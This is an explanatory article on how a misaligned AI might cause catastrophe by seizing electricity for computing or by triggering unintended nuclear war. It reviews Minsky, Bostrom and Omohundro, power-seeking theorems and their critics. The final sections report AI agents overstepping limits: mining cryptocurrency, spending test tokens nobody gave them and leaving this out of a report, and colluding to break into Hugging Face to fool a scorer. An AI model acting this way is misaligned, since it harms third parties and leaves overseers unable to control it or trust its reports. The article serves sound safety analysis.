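# How a superintelligent AI could cause catastrophe by taking electricity for computing or by setting off an unintended nuclear war

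## What are the two scenarios, and where do they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might contribute to a global catastrophe in many ways. Two of them involve things modern states already depend on, electricity and nuclear deterrence. In the electricity scenario, a powerful AI takes so much electricity for computing that human society can no longer function. In the nuclear scenario, AI in or near military command leads to a nuclear war that no government meant to start. Neither scenario has happened. The electricity scenario comes from thought experiments by computer scientists and philosophers and still rests mostly on argument. The nuclear scenario goes back to Cold War fears that machines would launch nuclear missiles, and parts of it have precedents in real command systems.

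### The electricity scenario, step by step

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field; nobody is known to have built one. Compute means the chips and running time available for calculation, together with the electricity they need. A misaligned goal is an AI's goal that differs from what its makers or users intended. An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to reach another goal, as a person might seek money to buy a house.

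With these terms, the scenario runs as follows:

1. A developer builds an AI that is superintelligent, or close to it, and that pursues a misaligned goal.
2. More computing would help the AI to reach that goal, so it seeks compute and electricity as instrumental goals.
3. The AI gains control of data centres, power stations or the people who run them, by purchase, by persuasion or by breaking into computer systems.
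4. Its demand outgrows the supply, and homes, waterworks, hospitals and food producers lose power.
5. People fail to switch the AI off or to take the electricity back.
6. The shortage lasts long enough, over enough of the world, to cause civilisational collapse: a lasting loss, over most of the world, of the institutions and supplies that keep people alive. (This is short of extinction.)

Each step requires the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. One very improbable step makes the whole chain improbable, however plausible the other steps are.

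In 1970, the statistician I. J. Good answered an objection many readers will have to the fifth step, that people could stop the machine by cutting its power. He thought this was "not as simple as that", because the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) reprints the passage in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Good's story makes the large assumption that the operators would keep taking staffing advice from the machine they are supposed to guard. But it is especially relevant to this scenario, because an AI that secured its electricity supply for computing would also gain control of the off switch and so become harder to stop.

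### Minsky's machine and Bostrom's paperclips

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is usually credited with the thought experiment behind the electricity scenario. In the familiar version, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The available computers are too weak, so the AI takes over the Earth's resources to build more. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig spread the story widely through their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose 2003 edition reports that Minsky "once suggested" it.

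There is less evidence for that attribution than its fame suggests. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on an AI safety research site, says only that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly originates" with Minsky. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) argued more generally that people who let a machine choose the means to their goals may find out too late that it has misread those goals. He thought the danger was greatest with programs that make themselves more powerful, where "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. He illustrated the warning with examples from fiction, none of which involves the Riemann hypothesis or a seizure of the world's computers.

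Minsky's earliest traceable description of a resource-grabbing machine comes from a later recollection in Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). It describes a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky was chairing Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine that tries to play perfect chess. Drexler wrote this down some 25 years later, so the exact wording deserves little weight, but the substance is credible. Chess illustrates the point at least as well as number theory does, because its rules fit on a page, yet perfect play could require more calculation than any existing computer can supply. A task can sound small and harmless even when there is no practical limit on how much computing power would help with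 it.

The earliest dated text that can be confidently cited for the Riemann version is a decade younger. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) named it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". An AI set to solve the problem turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium" (matter arranged for computing) and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky does not credit Minsky there, but he introduces the scenario as a variant of a failure that people often asked about, which suggests that the idea was already circulating. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which lukeprog also lists, came close to this idea even earlier. In the novel, a program spreads by breaking into computer systems and comes to seek resources and its own preservation.

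Yudkowsky also suggested two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI aims to serve people and tries to prove the theorem only as a means to that, but it fails to foresee that dismantling the solar system would harm them. In the second, proving the theorem is the AI's ultimate aim, perhaps its only one. The person who made the request had other wishes, including that somebody be alive to hear the answer, but the AI acquired none of them.

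He thought neither very likely. He argued that an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that its users would object, and that if such errors were a serious problem, smaller, survivable ones should appear in the laboratory first. He also thought it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" for builders to make the theorem an AI's only aim. The argument from cleverness works well against errors of foresight but is weak against a misaligned goal, because an AI may understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else. The charge of stupidity is dated because it depends on builders choosing an AI's ultimate aim and writing it in. Developers now train their systems on large amounts of data and feedback, and cannot easily tell what aim has resulted. The prediction about survivable errors is the part that observers can check against real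 systems.

The paperclip maximiser resembles Minsky's machine but is better known. It appears in two texts from 2003: a post that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list in March, and "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the scenario, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power over its surroundings, it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI manages production in a factory and starts by converting the Earth. Bostrom meant the scenario to show the danger of building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it goals that are safe for people, not to predict what will happen.

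In the paperclip thought experiment, the AI uses resources to make the product itself, while Minsky's machine needs computers only as a means to its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* compares the two and treats the Riemann problem as the case in which an AI might convert all available mass into processors. The electricity scenario comes from that case but is much less extreme. If an AI took the power that runs cities' pumps, refrigerators and telephone networks, the cities would stop working long before it had used up the Earth's matter. The thought experiments don't establish whether an AI that wanted more electricity would take it from people or build its own supply, nor do they explain how it would gain control of a grid. They show at most that a harmless-sounding goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour.

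### The nuclear scenario, step by step

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons once sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It is meant to let a state use its missiles before an attack can destroy them in their silos. However, leaders must act on the sensor data within minutes, with no explosion to confirm the attack.

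The scenario then runs like this:

1. A nuclear-armed state puts AI into its nuclear command and control, or into the intelligence and planning work that feeds it.
2. The AI produces a wrong result. It reports an attack that is not under way, for instance, or exaggerates the signs that an enemy is about to strike.
3. Officers and political leaders accept the result without enough checking, because they trust the machine or because time is short.
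4. The state launches nuclear weapons.
5. The other side retaliates, and the exchange grows.

In this chain the AI serves as decision support, which means it sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides. Psychologists call the weakness at the third step automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A state that let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself would remove the third step, and with it a person's last chance to doubt the warning.

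An unintended nuclear war can begin in three ways. The first is a technical accident, in which a missile launches without anyone ordering an attack. For example, a fault in a launch circuit might fire a missile during maintenance, and the country it hits might respond. The second is an unauthorised action, in which someone chooses to launch without the authority to do so, such as a submarine crew that fires without orders after losing contact with its capital. In the third, the proper authority deliberately orders an attack because of false information or misjudgement. This can happen even when every procedure works as designed. For example, a president might order a retaliatory strike because a radar shows missiles that do not exist.

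AI could play a part in any of these. A software fault might send a launch signal, or an intruder might use AI to forge an order. The chain above involves false information. Decision support affects this route most directly because its purpose is to supply information. The route also has precedents in the false alarms that Cold War warning systems produced, though none of them ended in a launch.

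### From the doomsday machine to present warnings

The fear of automated launch was familiar to the public by 1964, when Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* came out. In the film, a US general orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's authority, and the attack triggers an automatic Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can stop.

Two years later, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) imagined the United States and the Soviet Union racing to build superintelligent computers, one of which improves itself until it takes control of the planet. Minsky cites the novel in his 1984 epilogue. The computer controls the missiles and uses them to rule, so this is not really a story of unintended nuclear war. But as in the modern scenario, a government gives a machine a role in nuclear decisions because it fears that the other side will do so first.

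In the same year, a writer named Cade explained the reasoning behind that handover, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. A state that spent heavily on a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions of national policy. If the state restricted the machine's data, the advice would be worse. If it restricted nothing, control of the nation would in effect be "surrendered to the judgment of the robot". Cade expected rivalry to push states towards giving the machine unrestricted data, because those that held back would be dominated by those that did not. He was writing about government in general and about machines far beyond anything that existed, and he gave no evidence that leaders would behave this way. The dilemma nonetheless applies to much simpler software, because a president may keep the formal right to decide but have only the information that a program has selected.

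The Soviet Union built a system similar to Kubrick's machine. Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s, was meant to pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Perimeter's designers considered full automation but left the final step to duty officers in a bunker.

Arms-control specialists now mostly warn about less dramatic risks. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 even if no state gave a machine the power to launch. Militaries might adopt it before it was mature, or an adversary might overestimate its abilities and act on that belief. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement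 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement uses nuclear war as a measure of how serious the AI risk is. It doesn't claim that AI would start a nuclear war, though people sometimes cite it in support of that scenario.

### How capable the AI would have to be

The scenarios differ most in how capable the AI must be. Geist and Lohn worry that an immature system could help cause a nuclear war, whereas the electricity scenario requires a very capable AI with a misaligned goal. That AI must obtain and keep as much electricity as whole countries use, despite resistance from companies, engineers and armies. A mediocre system with the same goal might run up an enormous bill or crash a data centre, and its owners would shut it down.

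In the nuclear scenario, states have already built the warheads, chosen the targets and rehearsed the procedures, so an AI could set off a war by making a mistake at a bad moment. It need not be superintelligent or have any goal of its own. A program that classifies radar signals could make such a mistake.

Better software would make fewer mistakes, but it would not necessarily remove this danger. Officers on duty would learn to doubt a warning program that raised a false alarm every month, but they might be much less ready to question a false alarm from one that had been right for ten years.

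## Why would an AI seek electricity and computing power?

People who take the electricity scenario seriously usually explain it by instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. On this view, an AI built for chess or mathematics could seek electricity as a means, even though getting electricity is not its goal and nobody would deliberately make it one. In this literature, "power" normally means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Electricity is one source of power in that sense, and perhaps the most basic one for a computer program.

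### The informal argument

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave the first systematic version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives". He uses the word to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, without implying feelings or urges. His list includes self-improvement, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

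Omohundro returned to efficiency in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot does best to adopt a better search method early, because it makes the change once and benefits in every later game. He applied the same reasoning to every joule of energy and every bit of storage. He also described a "resource balance principle", by which a system divides its resources among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. This helps explain why a demand for computing becomes a demand for electricity. A data centre with chips sitting idle for lack of power needs more electricity, rather than more chips, to do more computing.

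Bostrom developed the argument from two theses in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", and again in *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, from which Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, the preservation of one's goals, better thinking, better technology and resources. He thought that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

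Philosophers mostly dispute whether an AI would probably pursue something just because it is useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even pursuit is not enough for a catastrophe. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The electricity scenario requires an AI that keeps acquiring electricity even when doing so would cause human society to collapse, and the usefulness of electricity does not by itself show that an AI would go that far.

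### What the theorems prove

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a mathematical model of resource-seeking in 2016. In the model, an agent cares about what happens in some regions of the world and is indifferent to the rest. If it can take more resources from a region it is indifferent to than it uses up in taking them, and can use the surplus to better achieve its goals elsewhere, its best strategy does not leave that region alone. So an AI with no interest in people wouldn't spare their power stations merely because it had nothing against them. But the model assumes that the agent gains more resources than it uses up, and much of the case for this scenario depends on showing that an AI could do so in a world with engineers and armies.

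*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general result. It concerns Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of separate states. In each state, the agent picks an action that leads to another state, and every state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

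In a toy example, an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to a single permanent outcome, such as being switched off. The second lets the agent choose among three other permanent outcomes. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the steps along the way don't count. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest. Three of the four follow the second action, so that action is best three times in four.

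The argument does not depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on the lone outcome in 6 of these and on one of the other three outcomes in the remaining 18. This is closer to what Turner and his co-authors proved. In their theorems, "most" means only that when the set of options behind one action contains a relabelled copy of the set behind another, then under suitable conditions at least as many of the reshuffled rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

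They also defined power as a quantity:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't influence it. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over the different reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the toy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1, the junction has a power of 3/4 and the lone outcome a power of 1/2. (A different distribution would change these figures but not the three-in-four chance.)

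If the second action led to a thousand outcomes instead of three, it would be the best choice 1,000 times in 1,001. Yet the average reward from the best of the thousand would be only about 0.999, compared with 0.75 for the best of three. Having more options makes it nearly certain that the agent does better, but not by much. The size of the gain matters when the agent must give something up to get the extra options.

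Turner and colleagues applied the result to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open, so most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost. By the same reasoning, an agent that maximises average reward would generally prevent people from switching it off if it could. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, which is the claim most relevant to electricity. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

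The theorems also rest on assumptions that no trained model meets. They assume that the agent's world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that its policy is the best possible one. Training produces a policy that scored well on the training tasks, and the paper acknowledges that such a policy is rarely the best possible in a complicated setting. The theorems also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, however unlikely anyone would be to choose it, whereas developers try to reward what they want. And the reward that shaped a model is not the same thing as the finished model's aim, if it has one.

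Later theorems apply to somewhat more realistic agents. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal for the result to hold, as long as changing its settings can easily point it at different targets. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) extended the shutdown result to trained agents under simplifying assumptions. Neither paper establishes how likely real training is to produce the aims in question.

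Thorstad shows why the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. His example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep, for instance. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the number of states did predict behaviour, we could make a dangerous AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

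The toy case has the same weakness. Suppose we split the lone outcome into ten versions of being switched off that differ only in the time shown on a clock. If each version gets its own independent reward, the second action is now best only 3 times in 13, although nothing of substance has changed. The rewards shouldn't be independent, because a sensible agent would value the ten versions almost equally. The theorem remains true, but a forecast depends heavily on which outcomes we count as different, and the theorem alone doesn't determine that.

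### An agent that never has enough

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published an argument directly about energy in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Cohen and Hutter explained the reasoning for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation.

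In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses: its reward follows the number on the box, or it follows whatever number the camera reads. A capable agent would want to know which is right, and it can easily find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent works to keep the camera reading 1 forever, and the state of the world matters to it only insofar as it affects the camera.

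Cohen and Hutter argue that even when the agent is receiving the maximum reward of 1, it can always make its future supply of 1s a little more secure. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that danger somewhat. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that uses an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote possibility of a comet. If such an agent could outcompete people for energy, it would leave them none for things like growing food.

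Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing its reward, and each extra unit of energy halves the remaining chance. After n units, the chance of failure is 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ. Ten units reduce it to about one in 100,000, twenty to about one in 105 million, and thirty to about one in 107 billion. The chance never reaches zero, so an agent that only maximises its chance of success, and gives up nothing to get energy, always has a reason to take more.

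This example assumes that the agent incurs no penalty for taking energy. Suppose instead that each unit carries a penalty as bad for the agent as a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The agent would then take 13 units and stop, because the fourteenth would reduce its risk by less than the penalty. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would stop at 23. When returns diminish this quickly, even a very small penalty keeps consumption modest. If they diminished more slowly, the agent would take far more. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore depends on how fast the returns to energy fall, as well as on the fact that they never reach zero.

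It also depends on how people would respond to the agent taking the energy. An agent with a remaining risk of one in 100,000 would be foolish to fight over the world's power stations if it had a one in 1,000 chance of losing. The calculation changes if people are a large part of the remaining risk, for example because they might remove the piece of paper. Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest. If that is true and the agent cares only about the camera, the argument is hard to fault. Without the assumption that it would win, the agent has good reason to leave the grid alone and stay on good terms with its operators.

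*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument but focuses more on timing. An agent that expects to seize control of its reward one day has reason to preserve itself, hide its intentions and gather power until it can safely try. Good behaviour from a weak agent would then be little evidence about how a strong one would act. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test, because a harmless agent and one waiting for its chance would behave alike until late in the process. Developers would need to inspect a system's reasoning as well as its behaviour.

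### Goals that can be satisfied

Many goals seem to need only a little electricity. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology first would be irrational for Sia, because it would delay the milk.

The standard reply, as in the halving example, is that an agent whose goal has a clear end point can still be unsure whether it has reached that point and whether the result will last. Sia can go on checking if she cares about the probability that the milk has arrived, or go on guarding the refrigerator if she wants the milk to stay fresh. The milk errand avoids this problem mainly because her goal includes getting the milk quickly. A deadline would also help, since a power station that takes three years to build is useless for an errand due by noon. Cohen and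 Hutter suggest a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation, and their argument gives no reason to fear an agent that cares about nothing after this afternoon.

A designer might instead build an agent that settles for a good enough result. If the agent in the halving example accepts any chance of failure below one in a million, 14 units satisfy it. This answers the claim that every goal leads to unlimited demand, but it gives less protection than it appears to. The agent may still choose an extreme plan, such as seizing a whole grid, because that plan also meets the threshold. The designer has to rule out such plans or penalize them, and also has to find a way to train the threshold into the system.

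The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, roughly, anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal. A thirtieth unit of energy then promotes the agent's goal, but so does almost anything else that helps, however slightly. Electricity therefore easily counts as useful for nearly every goal, but this tells us very little about whether an agent with other things to do will bother to acquire it.

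### What it costs to take more

In the toy version of Turner's result, suppose the rewards are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but choosing the second action, which has three possible outcomes, reduces the reward by c. The second action is then best with probability 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. When c is a quarter of the whole reward scale, this probability is almost exactly one half, so the advantage of having more options is gone. When c is half the scale, the probability is about 27%.

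Gallow rejects the argument that a superintelligence's greater ability would leave it with few downsides from actions that would ruin a company or an army. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the argument makes an unstated assumption about the superintelligence's desires. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence, and so we can't infer what it would see as a downside either.

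His point holds for only some of an action's drawbacks. An agent may dislike an action in itself, as most people dislike robbing others, and greater ability doesn't change that. But greater ability does reduce the time, effort and risk of failure that count against almost any plan. A superintelligence with no objection to taking a city's electricity would probably find it easier and less risky to take than a weaker system would, though building its own supply would get easier too.

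### Agents with random desires

In his main argument, Gallow grants Bostrom the assumptions that Sia has desires, that she is perfectly rational, and that we know so little about her desires that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks which choices she would probably make.

He proves that when Sia makes a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. For example, she is as likely to leave a power station alone as to seize it, if she has no later decisions to make. With more than two actions, some can be more likely than others, but each has some chance of being chosen: at least 25% when there are three, and at least 12.5% when there are four.

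This is compatible with the toy case because the two describe different situations. In the toy case, the agent chooses again at the junction and cares only about where it ends up. Gallow lets Sia care about the route as well. If she values calculating pi, for example, she may not want to stop in order to dismantle humanity. For sequences of choices, he finds biases towards actions that offer more choices later, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards resources, survival or better technology as such, though more electricity may sometimes give an agent more choices later.

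Gallow's result seriously weakens the claim that an arbitrary superintelligence would cause catastrophe by default, but it is less reassuring than it might seem. A 50% chance that a superintelligence would seize the grid would be alarming, and so would a 1% chance. An AI's desires also won't be chosen at random, which Gallow recognises but sets aside. Companies train AI to complete tasks that people will pay for, and many of those tasks go better with more computing power. The same companies train their systems not to steal. Which influence is stronger depends on the training, and Gallow calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

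Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute a different item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that might drop its goal tomorrow is less likely to carry out a plan that takes decades. But electricity remains just as useful to it for as long as it keeps the goal.

### Trained systems are not pure maximisers

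All these arguments are about agents that pursue a goal with perfect consistency, and today's language models do not obviously pursue one. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people would object to. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad contrasts this with the simple programs in well-known cases of misplaced goals, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

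The exchange shows that the model can recognise a monstrous reading of an instruction, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do during weeks of work with access to money and computers. Describing the right action is easier than taking it under pressure to finish a task. Developers also increasingly train models to succeed at long tasks, which can reward them for acquiring whatever the task requires. Even an agent that isn't a perfect maximiser may take something that isn't its own. During a test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

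Thorstad's stronger point is that a system might put slightly too much weight on finishing its work, and take some computing time it should have left alone, without being anywhere near willing to black out a continent. An advocate of the scenario has to explain why nothing else the system has learned to care about would stop it somewhere between the two. Cohen and his co-authors have an explanation for agents that care only about reward, but nobody has given a comparably precise one for systems with several aims.

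In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. Using decision theory, he concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may predict little, since we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a power station might give more power than a bank or a government's trust to an agent that wants to compute, but perhaps not to one that wants to persuade. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such comparisons plausibly matter less for them, because total control would include all three. The argument for instrumental goals is therefore most informative about an AI that is already close to taking over, and much less informative about one that is deciding whether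 to start taking electricity.

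## Have real AI systems taken resources they were not given?

AI systems have taken computing power, login credentials and digital tokens that nobody gave them. The clearest cases, from 2025 and 2026, all involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software. The amounts were small, and none of the agents tried to take over an electricity supply.

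The cases are evidence for different things. An agent that takes something because it helps with a task is doing what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But an agent may instead be exploiting a badly specified task, or doing something with no discernible purpose.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

The closest case to an AI seizing computing power involves ROME, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by ROME's developers, describes the incident. While they were training ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital coins.

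The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one instance, it opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It also diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks required neither.

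The developers called these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools and concluded that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They then added training examples meant to teach safer behaviour.

It is unclear, however, whether the agent mined cryptocurrency to achieve some further goal. Mining uses up computing power, and although the coins could in principle buy more of it, the developers do not describe the agent spending any or planning to. Nor do they say how many processors it diverted, for how long, or who would have received the proceeds. They also don't reproduce the logs, so outsiders can't rule out more mundane explanations. An agent that tries many commands during training might copy a mining script from material it has learned from, or install a program containing a hidden miner. ROME shows that an agent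 can divert computing power without being asked, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent sought computing power for a purpose.

Sometimes the purpose belongs to people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, researchers at the security company Symantec found an agent that attackers had designed to use other people's AI models without paying and to install mining software on computers it broke into. It was meant to work without human approval, but its operators had chosen the goal. (Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy that did not carry them out, so this is evidence of what the attackers intended and not of a successful theft.)

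### Test tokens taken to finish a job

In a smaller incident at OpenAI, it is much clearer why the model took the resources. On 26 June 2026, a model in training had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and publish some programs on Sepolia, a test network for developers. Publishing required a fee in test tokens, which have no value outside the network. OpenAI had given the model no tokens and no permission to spend anyone else's. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model searched and found 362 addresses, one of which held enough tokens, and paid the fee from that account.

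The model's written reasoning briefly addressed whether taking the tokens was ethical. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the reasoning then settled the question by describing the tokens as "effectively abandoned" and without value. The model's final report on the task left out where the tokens had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months later.

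The model sought the tokens so it could publish its programs, so the tokens were an instrumental goal that could be satisfied. Neither Engadget nor Tom's Guide describes the model gathering more for later use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

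The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

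The test's designers had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, in which the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not give them access. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

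Accounts of the agents' motive differ somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI wrote that they had inferred solutions might be there. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. METR's conclusion has better support, because the investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On either account, the agents were using Hugging Face to try to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

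Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They stored material in an account that belonged to a user of another company, and relayed traffic through a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. The agents took these resources because they were useful for the job.

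So the agents exploited a badly set task and also took resources as a means to an end. The impossible tasks explain why so many of them looked for a way to cheat, but not why they treated another company's servers as available to use. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on their shared message board quickly joined in. This percentage doesn't cover all the agents under test, most of which never found the board.

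The agents' interest in the scorer resembles the thought experiment about an agent that tampers with the camera supplying its reward. Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Self-preservation is a standard instrumental goal, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest, and several crashed their own runs. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, so the sacrifice was often small. Still, an agent interested only in its own score or survival would have had no reason to make it.

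The investigation can establish only a limited amount about motives. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, though they described those systems as "often-unreliable". They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. Their brief did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### Did the agents take over OpenAI's computers?

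Stuart Russell, the textbook author, said in November 2026 that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If agents had seized a large amount of computing power to use it, this would be the best evidence yet for the electricity scenario.

OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim. From 26 June to early July, agents had administrator access to a software service that many research programs shared, and their heavy use eventually made it unavailable. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI does not say what share of its computers this represented, so "a big chunk" is Russell's description. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), the activity on 19 July targeted automated systems that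 evaluated the models but did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

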